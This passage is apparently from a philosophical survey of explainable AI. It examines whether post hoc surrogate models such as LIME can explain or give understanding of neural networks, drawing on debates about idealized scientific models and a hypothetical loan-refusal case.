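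Rudin's remedy is to make the predictions with models that people can read. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, agrees that readable models are preferable where they predict equally well, as they often seem to with data in tables. Where they predict worse, Räz notes, the bank's model would fit the world less well, so the bank would give up a different kind of truth. The remedy also leaves open how to explain the deep networks that people still use for images and language.

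### Durán's comparison with Ptolemy

Ptolemy's model placed the earth at rest in the middle of the universe. Each planet moved on a small circle, whose centre travelled around the earth on a larger one. The model predicted retrograde motion, the periodic backward drift of a planet such as Mars across the night sky. But it did not explain the drift, which occurs because the earth and Mars both orbit the sun and the earth regularly overtakes Mars.

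Knoks and Raleigh report that Durán thinks typical post hoc explanations of networks are in the same position. Durán treats "explanation" as a success term, so a model that gives no genuine knowledge of its target does not explain it, however well it predicts. Durán's *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021) also objects that researchers have long treated classifications as explanations. A surrogate that only labels an application "refuse" repeats the network's classification without explaining it.

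Durán adds that, since people study the surrogate and not the network, the two must have some formal connection, such as a shared structure, before a conclusion about one can carry over to the other. Durán complains that nobody specifies this connection. Knoks and Raleigh agree, at least for methods that treat the network as a black box, and warn that a vague appeal to similarity is not enough, because almost any two things are similar in some respect.

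The comparison with Ptolemy works well for a network's internal computation. Ptolemy's model predicts the planets' positions but is wrong about what they depend on. Mars would stop drifting backwards if the earth stood still, but in his model it drifts backwards even though the earth is still. A surrogate is just as unreliable for predicting what would happen if an engineer switched off one of the network's units.

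The comparison with Ptolemy is worse for the way outputs depend on inputs. Nobody could move the planets to test his model, but LIME changes a network's inputs and fits its surrogate to the resulting outputs. *Idealizations and Understanding* (Sullivan and Khalifa, 2019) describes the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's test, under which a fiction explains only if there is a key for translating statements about it into statements about the real structures or causes. Ptolemy's circles have no such key. LIME's weights have one when the fit is good, since a weight of +0.5 on "wonderful" translates into a claim about how far the network's score falls without that word, though not into a claim about hidden units.

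### Fleisher's reply

The fullest defence of surrogates comes from Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, who gave the rationalization objection its name. Some critics say that post hoc methods produce only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding better. Fleisher answers a more modest version of the objection, because it is easier to defend and would still be damaging if it were sound:

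- Surrogates do not compute the same function as the network.
- Surrogates match the network's outputs imperfectly.
- If a surrogate has both of these faults, it probably does not give people a significant degree of understanding.
- Therefore surrogates do not give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, relying on an account of understanding drawn mainly from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this account, a person understands why something is so if they grasp an explanation of it. The explanation consists of information about the causal patterns that bear on it. To grasp the explanation, the person must accept it and be able to exploit and manipulate the information.

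A causal pattern is a regular way in which changing one thing changes another. It may hold only within limits and may have exceptions. Suppose the bank's network refused an applicant, and that for people in similar circumstances a small reduction in debt raises the network's score by a predictable amount. If the applicant accepts this and can work out how paying off a particular loan would change the score, they understand to some degree why the network refused them. Fleisher offers this account only as a sufficient condition, so there may be other ways to understand.

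The main example from science is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature above absolute zero and R a constant. If someone heats a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin, the law predicts that the pressure will rise by 10 percent. The usual derivation treats the molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. No real molecules are like that. The law's predictions are also slightly off in ordinary conditions and badly off at high pressures and low temperatures.

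The law thus has both faults raised in the objection, since it misrepresents how pressure arises and gives some wrong values. Yet a student who learns it understands something new about gases. Fleisher concludes that a surrogate can also give significant understanding, and that this requires neither perfect fidelity nor a similar algorithm.

The analogy holds only if a surrogate's falsehoods are idealizations, which are deliberate and serve a purpose, rather than errors. Fleisher gives three signs that they are idealizations.

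Idealizations make models simpler. People can work through a linear model with pen and paper, but not a deep network. This simplicity counts only when the model also predicts well, since, as Fleisher admits, it is easy to make a simple model that is hopelessly wrong.

Falsehoods in a model can also show what makes no difference. A physicist who sets the forces between molecules to zero, a value everyone knows is false, signals that these forces hardly matter in ordinary conditions. Similarly, when LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, the grey shows that the rest of the picture made no important difference.

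Idealizations can also focus attention on one causal pattern by suppressing others. Vampire bats that have fed will share blood with bats that have not. To explain how this could evolve, biologists use a model in which bats that help each other do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is far from true of bats but keeps chance and the shuffling of genes from obscuring the benefit of sharing. LIME similarly covers only small changes to the input. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can more easily act on advice about a small change than about a large one.

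The last two signs are hard to reconcile. If the grey flags what makes no difference, the greyed-out patches hardly matter, but if it is there only to focus attention, they may matter a good deal. Nothing in the picture shows which reading is right. LIME can also drop a feature because the user asked for no more than K features and this one came next on the list. A physicist who ignores the forces between molecules has a reason to think they are small, but LIME can give a feature a zero without any reason to think its effect is small.

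Fleisher also considers the more basic doubt that, if nobody understands the network, nobody can tell whether a surrogate's account of it is true or a just-so story. Fleisher replies that scientists are in roughly the same position with evolution or the climate, which they know only through imperfect models. They judge those models by how well they fit the evidence, predict and explain, and people can judge surrogates in the same way. Oh sets similar conditions, asking researchers to acknowledge that post hoc explanations are approximate and to test them rigorously against evidence. Fleisher argues only that nothing rules surrogates out in principle, and concedes that many current uses would fail, since methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree and people can manipulate them.

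It also keeps more of the truth requirement than it may seem to. Fleisher insists that if a bank tells an applicant that a low income led to the refusal, income must really have driven the decision. The surrogate may be false about how the network computes, but the information people take from it has to be true. This blocks the original argument's move from step 3 to step 4 without giving up step 1.

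### What good a falsehood does

Fleisher relies on the fact that philosophers generally agree that idealized models can provide understanding, though they agree much less about why. In *The puzzle of model-based explanation*, Aydinonat describes three claims that are hard to reconcile: good explanations are true, idealized models explain, and idealizations are false. The philosophers below differ over which claim to give up or reinterpret. They write about science in general, so the applications to surrogates are this reference's own.

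Catherine Elgin holds that falsehoods are part of the content of scientific understanding. She requires only that a statement be "true enough", meaning that people can safely neglect its distance from the truth. Potochnik, in *Idealization and Many Aims*, agrees but thinks that whether a statement is true enough also depends on what people want to understand. Biologists often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the effect of chance on which traits spread. This assumption is acceptable in a study of natural selection, provided that drift has not overwhelmed selection, but not in a study of drift, because it removes what is being studied.

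Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that idealizations help because they are false. Game theory explains how cooperation benefits both bacteria and governments. A biologist who adds accurate genetics to the model of the bacteria gets a truer account of them but loses the pattern they share with governments.

On this view, the straight line in a linear surrogate can be useful in itself, because it shows a pattern that the network's full complexity would hide. Whether it is acceptable depends on the question. A linear surrogate assumes that each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. It may be good enough for an applicant deciding whether to pay off some debt, but it cannot help an auditor who suspects that the network penalizes debt more heavily in young applicants, because the assumption rules out that possibility, just as assuming an infinite population rules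 out genetic drift.

Potochnik still requires some truth, since the pattern must really be present in the phenomenon. As Aydinonat observes, this brings back a version of the puzzle of how a false model can correctly show what is responsible for something. For surrogates, the question is how to tell whether the pattern is in the network or is a product of the method. The most direct check is to change the network's inputs and see whether the pattern holds.

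Michael Strevens gives falsehoods a narrower role. The ideal gas model assumes that molecules exert no forces on one another. In his view, this flagrant falsehood indicates that such forces make no difference to the behaviour the gas law explains. The model must still be right about whatever does make a difference. Strevens would therefore accept a surrogate only if whatever it leaves out makes no difference to the output. The formula 2x − y meets this condition near (1, 1) in Network A, because the unit it ignores is inactive there. A list of ten words offered as an explanation would not meet it if an eleventh word also affected the output.

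However, models do not always divide neatly into true and false parts. Aydinonat reports an objection from the philosopher Collin Rice, who argues that idealizations are often built into the mathematics and distort even the relations that the model is supposed to get right. LIME has this problem because its weights, which are meant to be accurate, come from fitting a straight line, which is meant to be a harmless falsehood. The weights also change with the width of the sampling, as they did for Network A.

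Sullivan and Khalifa deny that falsehoods contribute anything to understanding beyond convenience. To show this for the ideal gas law, they replace it with a more accurate equation:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here N is the number of molecules and k is a constant. The term with B corrects for forces between pairs of molecules, the term with C for forces among triplets, and so on. When the gas is thin, V is large and the corrections almost vanish, leaving PV = NkT, which is the ideal gas law in different notation. For a mole of carbon dioxide at room temperature, the corrections come to about half a percent when the gas fills 24 litres, roughly its volume at atmospheric pressure, and about 12 percent when it fills one litre.

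The accurate equation therefore shows that the forces hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming that they don't exist. The false assumption leads to the same conclusion with less work, but the conclusion is correct only because the corrections in the accurate equation are small. If they had been large, the assumption would still have implied that they were irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa infer that only the approximately true parts of an idealized model have epistemic value, meaning value for knowing or understanding.

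Their opponents could reply that scientists might never have noticed what is irrelevant without the false assumption. Sullivan and Khalifa answer by imagining people who realize that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community that has banished Einstein. The pretence leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with epistemic value. Sullivan and Khalifa present their argument as shifting the burden of proof, not as proving that falsehoods can never contribute.

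If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, a surrogate is useful only to the extent that people can draw true statements about the network from it. For a single question, the accurate alternative is often easy to get. A bank can just run its network again, whereas a physicist needs a long calculation to do without the ideal gas law. Surrogates are more useful for questions about many inputs, because thousands of separate answers would be as hard to take in as the network itself. Even then, Sullivan and Khalifa would say that the surrogate makes the answers legible and that the answers explain because they are true. Potochnik describes Khalifa's earlier view as holding that idealizations "scaffold human cognition" towards approximately true explanations.

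Potochnik's best evidence against them is that scientists keep using idealized models after better ones become available. But convenience would also explain this, and Potochnik accepts that someone can consistently still require truth. For surrogates, the practical difference is small. All of these philosophers require a surrogate to be right about the dependence it is used to explain, and none would be satisfied with high fidelity alone. They would disagree about whether a bank should replace a five-rule tree with an equally readable but more accurate one. Sullivan and Khalifa would see only benefits, while Potochnik might object that the cruder tree shows a broader pattern.

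### Too complicated or false

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe a dilemma. Many deep networks are so complicated that people can understand them only by simplifying, and the simplifications usually include falsehoods. An explanation of such a network is therefore either too complicated to grasp or false, and either way people seem unable to use it.

They suggest treating explanation and understanding differently. Explanations of networks would have to be true, which for many questions means waiting until researchers know how the networks work. Understanding would not have to be wholly true, so people could gain a moderate amount of it from simplified models in the meantime. (Páez also turns to understanding, but gives up on explanation in the traditional sense.) People would not need to believe anything false to do this because, as Jonathan Kvanvig points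 out, researchers can use a model while keeping in mind where it goes wrong, as a traveller can use a flat map without believing that the earth is flat.

This solution is not open to Khalifa, who holds that understanding something is knowing an explanation of it, or coming close to knowing one, so understanding and explanation must meet the same standard of truth. Beisbart and Räz say that philosophers with this view must either drop the truth requirement for both or show that true explanations can use idealized models.

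The dilemma also does not apply to every question. Many questions about single outputs have short answers that are both true and easy to understand, such as "The network would have accepted this applicant with an income 2,000 higher." Such answers are not available when someone asks how the network computes its decisions, or what it does across all possible applicants.

Kvanvig's advice also assumes that people know where the model goes wrong. Räz makes it a minimal requirement that authors label idealizations as such, and warns that the labels tend to disappear when others repeat the explanation. A simplified account may also mislead laypeople if it doesn't say how it departs from the full story, but listing every departure brings back the complexity that the simplification was meant to remove. Räz suggests that an expert could explain the departures that matter for each person's purposes,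 which would work but would take much more work than sending everyone the same summary.

### What the physicist knows

Even an expert may not know how a surrogate departs from the deep network it models. Knoks and Raleigh side with Fleisher on the question of principle, and think that critics who see something fundamentally wrong with surrogates go too far. But they consider pseudo-understanding a pressing danger until someone can say when a simplification is legitimate, because economists and physicists know what their models leave out, while people who use a surrogate usually do not.

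A physicist who knows about the forces between molecules can calculate, before doing any experiment, that the gas law can safely ignore them for carbon dioxide at 24 litres but not at one litre. Someone with only the formula 2x − y cannot tell that it stops describing Network A once x + y exceeds 3.

This is a strong objection to Fleisher's claim that surrogates and scientific models are in roughly the same position, but the history of the gas law weakens it somewhat. Robert Boyle published the relation between pressure and volume in 1662, long before anyone had a developed theory of molecular forces, so the law's early users did not know what it left out either. They learned its limits by measuring gases under more extreme conditions. People can test a surrogate in the same way, by comparing it with the network on inputs further and further from the original. If they have the weights of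 a ReLU network, they can also work out the exact region around an input where a linear formula holds, which is how a reader of Network A's weights can find the limit at x + y = 3.

Networks are harder to explain than gases because of their size. A fixed amount of gas has only a few quantities to vary, and its departures from the ideal gas law usually change smoothly as the pressure rises. A photograph can have millions of pixel values, far too many to test in every combination, and a network's output may change abruptly in some directions and hardly at all in others. The region where a linear formula is exact may be too small to include any change that matters to a person. Physicists can use a theory of molecules for conditions that no one has tested, but most large networks still have no comparable theory.

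## Understanding or justification in place of explanation

Some philosophers accept that surrogates do not explain networks, at least in the traditional sense, but doubt that this matters much. They think people need something else, perhaps enough understanding of a network to use it, reasons they can assess, or good grounds for relying on its decisions.

### Páez's turn to understanding

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argues that the field should aim at understanding because it cannot meet the factivity requirement, which is that explanations must be true. Páez's reason is that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers. That claim now looks too strong, since the Anthropic researchers who studied the sentence about Dallas have traced parts of such paths. Páez adds that many networks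 are stochastic because chance plays a part in choosing the data and in training. But chance in training only affects which network the bank ends up with, and Páez later says in *Axe the X in XAI* that a trained network does not behave stochastically.

Two other reasons to aim for understanding or justification instead of explanation do not depend on truth. A doctor or parole officer who uses a network will not become a computer scientist, so an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to them. Trust also depends on what people stand to lose, so a better explanation does not necessarily increase trust.

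Páez points out that people can understand something without being able to state an explanation of it. An orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can show someone how Earth overtakes Mars better than a written account of retrograde motion can. A subway map distorts distances and tunnel routes, but it helps passengers because it shows the stations and connections correctly.

Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a whole system, which they call objectual understanding. Páez argues that understanding why something happened depends on objectual understanding. Someone who knows only that greenhouse gases warm the earth can't say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to the temperature, because that takes some knowledge of how the atmosphere works. Similarly, an applicant who knows only that debt led to a refusal can't say what a higher income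 would have changed. Páez therefore prefers global surrogates to local methods such as LIME.

In the 2019 paper, Páez also warns against settling for "functional understanding", comparing it to trusting an oracle. Such understanding covers what a system is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs, but not how it produces them. The warning applies to global surrogates too, however, since a decision tree fitted to outputs would be the same for Network A and its six-unit copy. The tree covers more cases than LIME does, but like LIME, it doesn't show how the network produces its outputs.

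### Toy surrogate models

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* (2024), accepts this limit. Scientists use "toy model" for a very simple, highly idealized model, such as Boyle's law. A toy surrogate model is a surrogate simple enough for non-experts to follow, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. It helps people understand which function the network computes, but not the algorithm that computes it. It also needs inputs that mean something to its users, such as income or age.

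A toy model in science usually has the same target as the detailed models. For example, Boyle's law and a full theory of molecules are both about gases. The target of a toy surrogate, however, is another model, which may track only useful correlations in its data. Páez concludes that toy surrogates fit neither of the two standard kinds of idealization.

A Galilean idealization makes a problem easier to solve, and scientists hope to remove it when their methods improve. If engineers removed all the simplifications from a surrogate, they would be left with the network they wanted to explain. An Aristotelian idealization keeps only the factors that make a difference, which is how Strevens thinks idealized models explain. Páez objects that engineers can build many equally accurate surrogates that use different features, with no ground truth for choosing between them.

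That last objection, which would also count against Fleisher's defence of surrogates, is unconvincing because the network itself is the ground truth. If one tree uses income and another uses tax paid, the bank can change one in an application, hold the other fixed and see whether the output changes. Páez's evidence is a remark by Benjamin Letham and colleagues about models of the world, where such experiments are often impossible.

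Páez instead treats toy surrogates as tools that are valuable if they help people use and manipulate the model they represent. In one example, a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, sorted patients by their risk of type 2 diabetes. Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a single tree from it. The tree performed worse than the forest, but people correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a list of rules.

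According to Páez, to understand such a system, a person must know which features matter most and how they combine to produce the output, and must be able to connect the features and outputs to things in the world. The surrogate has to approximate the system reasonably well, and user studies have to show that people can follow it. Páez calls the general rules in a tree "functional scaffolding" because a person can follow a different branch to work out what the system would do in another case. For example, a patient can see that lower cholesterol combined with less tobacco affects the risk category.

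The patient should be careful with this information, since the tree describes how the forest classifies people rather than how diabetes works. A change that moves someone into the low-risk category may not make them less likely to fall ill, because the forest may have learned only a correlation. Páez admits that toy surrogates do not supply the missing causal knowledge and offers them as a first step towards it.

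Páez's other two examples are models fitted directly to data rather than imitations of an opaque model. Letham and colleagues produced rules for predicting stroke risk, and Jongbin Jung and colleagues produced a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only age and previous failures to appear in court, yet it did about as well as random forests trained on 64 features. This result supports Rudin's proposal to replace opaque models more than it supports explaining them with surrogates.

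### Understandable AI

Erasmus and colleagues hold that four standard accounts of explanation apply to networks just as they do to anything else. Páez replies with a dilemma. If an explanation is whatever produced an output, whether or not anyone knows what that was, then every output trivially has one. If it is a true description that someone can give, Páez thinks networks' outputs have none.

Besides the law-based account discussed earlier, Hempel proposed explaining an event by a statistical law that made it highly probable. A law such as "this network nearly always recognizes cats" makes a correct label probable, but Páez objects that this law only restates that the network is reliable. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this objection by changing the question from why the network produced a single output to why it is accurate overall.

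One of the remaining two accounts explains things by physical processes, and the other by parts and their activities. Páez replies that units in a network pass on numbers, not energy or momentum, so calling them causes is only an analogy. The chips that run the network have physical causes and effects, but nobody could match these to the steps of the calculation.

The reply about statistical laws is persuasive, but the reply about causes is weaker because it assumes that causation requires a certain kind of physical process. On the interventionist account, an engineer who switches off a unit in Network A and sees the output change has found a cause. Páez even suggests that this kind of approach would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better, so the argument does not rule out causal explanations of networks.

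Páez proposes speaking of "understandable AI" and measuring understanding by success in using the system. The proposal draws on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, for whom understanding is the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a desired change. Fixing a system, profiting from it and even gaming it are signs of understanding. The abilities that matter vary from person to person, since a developer may need to find a fault while a patient needs to know what to change. Researchers can test for these abilities more easily than for a mental act of grasping.

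Páez thinks this kind of understanding does not require truth. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski disagree, because wrong answers to what-if questions seem to show a lack of understanding. Páez objects that we cannot check many what-if statements. That is a fair point about the climate, but the bank can check what-if statements about a network by changing an application and running the network again. Success therefore requires true answers about what the network would do, even if they come from a tree that misdescribes how it works. Fleisher reached nearly the same position but kept the word "explanation".

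### Reasons in place of machinery

A city council might explain a ban on tall buildings by saying that it wants to protect a park and believes the ban is necessary. Nobody asks what happened in the councillors' brains. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli uses a case like this in a five-premise argument that people affected by a network's decisions need the kind of explanation that people give of one another.

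1. When a machine takes over a human job, such as deciding on parole, the same standards of explanation should apply unless there is a special reason to change them.
2. People generally assess human decisions by looking at beliefs and desires, without a description of the brain.
3. Human reasoning is no easier to describe in full than a deep network's computation.
4. Explanations that cite beliefs and desires are short enough to follow, and they let people predict what the decision-maker will do.
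5. These two features are often enough for someone who knows the relevant standards to judge whether a decision was justified.

Zerilli concludes that a short, predictive explanation of a network's decision is often good enough, even if it does not describe how the network computes. The explanation need not show that the decision was good. If a classifier treats snow as a sign of a wolf, anyone can see that its label was unjustified, because snow is not a feature of wolves.

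It is less clear that a network has any beliefs to describe. Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires to make its behavior easier to predict. For example, people can predict a chess computer's moves fairly well without reading its code by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win.

Zerilli applies the strategy to a network that uses 80 facts about an offender to predict whether they will reoffend. Zerilli treats those facts as the network's beliefs, along with the generalizations it learned in training, perhaps including one that offenders over 21 with very serious offences are high-risk. Its desires are trivial, since its only goal is to assign a risk category. Zerilli says it does not matter whether anything inside the network corresponds to these states, as long as attributing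 them helps people predict what it will do.

On this view, two networks that always give the same outputs have the same beliefs, even if they work differently inside. That is acceptable if a belief is just a pattern in behaviour. But Zerilli also wants an explanation to cite the factors that actually influenced the decision, and treats these as the factors from which people could reliably predict it. Factors that predict a decision may not have influenced it. In one of Zerilli's own cases, which resembles Rudin's example of COMPAS, an explanation cites race and predicts a model's scores well, although the model does not use race. Zerilli considers this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it identifies a real correlation. It might well interest a sociologist, but it gives the wrong answer to a prisoner who wants to know whether the model used race.

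Talk of beliefs also seems mostly unnecessary to the argument. Zerilli accepts explanations in other terms if they are equally short and predictive. "The network refuses people whose debts exceed 40 percent of income" is as useful as "the network believes that such people do not repay" but doesn't suggest that the network has an opinion about repayment.

Zerilli allows that some cases need more. Engineers have to know how a system works to repair a malfunction. Sometimes the reason for a decision is clear but puzzling, as when a system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. This was probably because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively, and someone who didn't know that could not judge a recommendation based on the correlation.

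### Ersatz understanding

The charge of "ersatz understanding", which Fleisher answered in a modest form, comes from Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*. According to the trade publication HealthExec, they call the supposed benefits of these explanations "fool's gold" because the explanations reveal little about the black box that still makes the decisions.

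Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, illustrate the danger with a hypothetical law school that admits students based on their admission test scores and college grades. A neural network draws a curved boundary between acceptance and rejection, and a straight line matches the curve well near a test score of 165. At a score of 175, the line puts the minimum grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the line would aim much too low.

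This example uses one line for everyone, whereas LIME would fit a new line for each applicant. Babic and Cohen know this and think it makes matters worse. They compare LIME to someone who tells a man they won't date him because he is under six feet tall, but a month later is dating a man of five foot eight, so height can't have been the real reason.

The comparison is fair if the school presents a local line as its general admissions rule. Otherwise it is unfair, because a local explanation covers only small changes to one applicant's record. A curve has different slopes in different places, so it is not insincere to describe it differently in each. Applicants still need to know how far they can trust the line, and they cannot learn this from LIME's weights alone.

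Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations may not reproduce a network's reasoning. They argue that the explanations can still improve functional understanding, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The last benefit depends on the clinician checking the explanation rather than only repeating it. If an explanation points to a shadow on a scan and the clinician confirms that the shadow is abnormal, the clinician has a good reason for the diagnosis whether or not the network used it.

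### Trust without understanding

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) proposes that people affected by automated decisions should have a right to a justification, not an explanation. It distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Suppose John donates blood to find out whether he has an infection, because he can't be bothered to see his doctor. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

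Babic and colleagues argue that post hoc explanations are supposed to give a network's motivating reasons but usually fail to. A patient placed low in the queue for a kidney by a network needs normative reasons instead, which might concern how the ranking weighs need, the chance of a successful transplant and fairness between groups. Babic and colleagues want people, not software, to do this moral reasoning.

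They also argue that trust doesn't require understanding. People have relied on paracetamol for decades without a full account of how it works, and Babic and colleagues attribute trust in such drugs to clinical trials and regulators. Understanding can also reduce trust. If a transparent algorithm for allocating organs penalized patients who drove red sports cars, people who understood it would trust it less.

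The sports car example is a problem for Babic and colleagues' own proposal, because people would object to that algorithm only if they knew it took cars into account. They also allow that perhaps a patient's race should never enter into the decision, whatever the consequences. We could not tell whether race had influenced the decision just by looking at who received organs. Some justifications therefore depend on knowing what influenced the decision, which is part of what an explanation was supposed to provide.

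Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend trust in opaque medical systems on the basis of reliability. In their view, which they call computational reliabilism, a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output if the system usually gives correct results, even though nobody can follow its calculation. They list four indicators of reliability:

- verification and validation, which check that the program does the intended calculation and that its results fit the evidence
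- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when assumptions or conditions change
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, which specialists use to build the system and judge its results.

Durán and Jongsma think that even when reliability makes a result trustworthy, a doctor deciding what to do must still consider what is best for the patient.

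Páez objects that a network's good record may not last, because patterns in past data may not hold in future data, a problem called dataset shift. A bank's network that did well while interest rates were low may do badly when they rise. Robustness analysis can catch some of these failures, but only for changes that someone has thought to test. A refused applicant also can't learn from an overall record whether the refusal was a mistake, or what to do about it.

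### A refused applicant who can predict the bank

Suppose that 100 people apply for loans, 20 from the north of a city and 80 from elsewhere. The bank's network, trained on loan officers' past decisions, refuses everyone from the north and accepts everyone else. Of the 20 northerners, 18 have savings below 1,000, as do 3 of the other 80. A surrogate model fitted to these decisions gives the rule "refuse anyone with savings below 1,000", which matches the network on 95 of the 100 applications. Maya, a northerner with savings of 600, asks why the bank refused her, and the bank tells her that her savings were too low.

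Maya can now predict 95 of the 100 decisions. She saves until she has 1,500 and reapplies, but the network still refuses her. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, she did not understand the network, because she was wrong about how to change its decision. Páez's measure of understanding gives the right result if researchers test Maya on what happens when an applicant's details change. If they only ask her to predict decisions about other people, she will seem to understand the network very well.

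The bank's rule is also short and predictive, as Zerilli requires, but it defeats the purpose of the explanation. Low savings, unlike living in the north, are a respectable reason to refuse a loan, so Maya would wrongly conclude that the refusal was justified and see no reason to complain. Zerilli could reply that a good explanation must also predict the network's decisions in unfamiliar cases, such as northerners with high savings. That would rule out the savings rule, but it would also mean that accuracy on ordinary applicants is not enough.

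Maya's understanding is ersatz, as Babic and colleagues would say, but not because the explanation was post hoc. The bank could change only the address on her application, run the network again, and tell her that the network would have accepted her at an address elsewhere in the city. This explanation would also be post hoc and leave out the hidden units, but it would be true and she could use it.

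Even without an explanation of Maya's case, an auditor who grouped the decisions by district would see that the bank had refused all 20 northerners. This supports the call for justification, since the bank would have to defend the pattern. But Maya can't find the pattern from her own refusal, and the auditor would first have to think of comparing districts.

A record of reliability could hide the problem altogether. If the bank validates its network against its officers' past decisions, the network will score well because those decisions contain the same prejudice. Checking the network against repayments would be better, but the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused.

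Suppose the bank had instead told Maya, "Our model believes that people from the north do not repay." This may be false as a description of the network, since perhaps nothing inside it corresponds to that belief. But she would have known what to complain about and that saving more would not help.

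## Being an explanation and leading to one

The bank's network refused Maya because it refuses applicants who live in the north. Telling her that it has beliefs about people from the north could lead her to this explanation, even if it has no such beliefs.

A scaffold's content can itself be the explanans, or people can use the scaffold as a tool for finding the explanans. The objection that surrogates are false is strongest against a surrogate that is supposed to be the explanans, because a false tool can still lead people to a true explanation.

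### When a model is the explanation

In *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*, Lawler and Sullivan draw this distinction for scientific models. They treat an explanation as a set of statements that answers a why- or how-question, and a model's content as whatever is true according to the model. According to the ideal gas model, for example, molecules exert no forces on one another. They then try to define "model explanation", an explanation that a model itself provides.

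Lawler and Sullivan adapt their first candidate, Appeal, from Alisa Bokulich. It requires only that the explanation justifiably appeal to properties or behaviour of an idealized model. In one species of sparrow, feathers vary from pale to dark. A model from game theory shows that this variation can be a stable way for birds to mark their status and so avoid fights over resources. Lawler and Sullivan find Appeal too weak, because the success of the strategy explains the variation, and a biologist can state that without mentioning the model.

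Identity, their second candidate, comes from Rohwer and Rice (2016), in *How Are Models and Explanations Related?*. It requires the model's content to be identical to the explanation. This causes trouble when a model contains a false assumption. For example, to explain how a stone dropped in calm water eventually produces a regular pattern of waves, physicists assume that the water is infinitely deep. The true explanation is that the water is deep enough for its exact depth not to matter. A depth of about 28 percent of the wavelength is enough (2.8 metres for waves 10 metres long). Rohwer and Rice therefore count this true statement as part of the model, as a second reading of the false assumption. Lawler and Sullivan object that scientists do not usually add such readings to their models, even when they know that an assumption is false. Identity also excludes explanations that combine a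 model with facts the model leaves out.

The definition Lawler and Sullivan keep, called Core, requires only that the core of the model's content be identical to the core of the explanation. In an explanation that cites a law, the core is the law and the conditions for applying it. In a mechanistic explanation, it is the description of the crucial parts of the mechanism. They do not fully define a core, but they require a core statement to contribute to the explanation's power and play a substantive role in that particular model. Many biological models assume an infinite population, so an explanation that shares only this assumption with a model does not count as that model's explanation. Comparing similar models of the same phenomenon can help locate the core, because results that hold when the assumptions change are more likely to belong to it.

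"Scaffolding Explanations of Deep Neural Networks" calls an explanation model-induced if building or using the model was a decisive part of arriving at it, even if the explanation contains nothing from the model. Explanations that satisfy Appeal but not Core are often model-induced.

### Bees, fluids and rainbows

Lawler and Sullivan apply their definitions to three models that philosophers often call explanatory. They assume that the scientists' explanations are correct and ask only what part each model plays in them.

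Honeybees tend to leave a food source with their crops (the stomachs in which they carry nectar) only partly full because they maximize energy efficiency rather than their rate of energy intake. Biologists found this explanation with a model that predicts the bees' behaviour well, where rival models failed. The model assumes an arbitrarily large population, no overlap between generations and constant selection pressure. Lawler and Sullivan argue that it yields its result only with all these assumptions together, so they belong to the model's core. But none of them is part of the reason a bee leaves a flower. The model's core therefore differs from the explanation's core, which makes the explanation model-induced.

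Their second model represents a fluid as point particles that can move in only six directions on a hexagonal grid. It reproduces the flow of real fluids, including the parabolic profile of momentum across a pipe. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice say that the model can explain this flow because it belongs to the same universality class as real fluids, a group of systems that behave alike on a large scale despite differing in detail. Lawler and Sullivan reply that belonging to the class justifies using the model to study fluids and may explain why different fluids flow alike, but that why the profile in a pipe is parabolic is a separate question. Even if belonging to the class did answer that question, the explanation would cite the class and not the particles on the grid.

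The last case is the faint extra bands that sometimes appear inside a rainbow. They come from the interference of light waves in raindrops, but physicists make sense of them with the help of light rays, which are a fiction. How nearly light behaves like rays depends on

β = 2πa/λ,

where a is the radius of the drop and λ the wavelength of the light. For a drop of radius 0.5 millimetres and green light, β is about 6,000, and the larger it is, the better the fiction works. A full calculation with waves also predicts the bands, but it is so complicated that it hides what they depend on, much as a list of weights does for a network. Some philosophers think that rays help physicists to interpret the mathematics of waves, and Batterman thinks that rays help them to set up the equations. Either way, according to Lawler and Sullivan, the finished explanation is about waves and raindrops.

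They conclude that models are special in how they help people discover explanations. If so, the use of false models gives much less reason to think that explanations can be false. They admit that this does not rule out an explanation with an idealization at its core.

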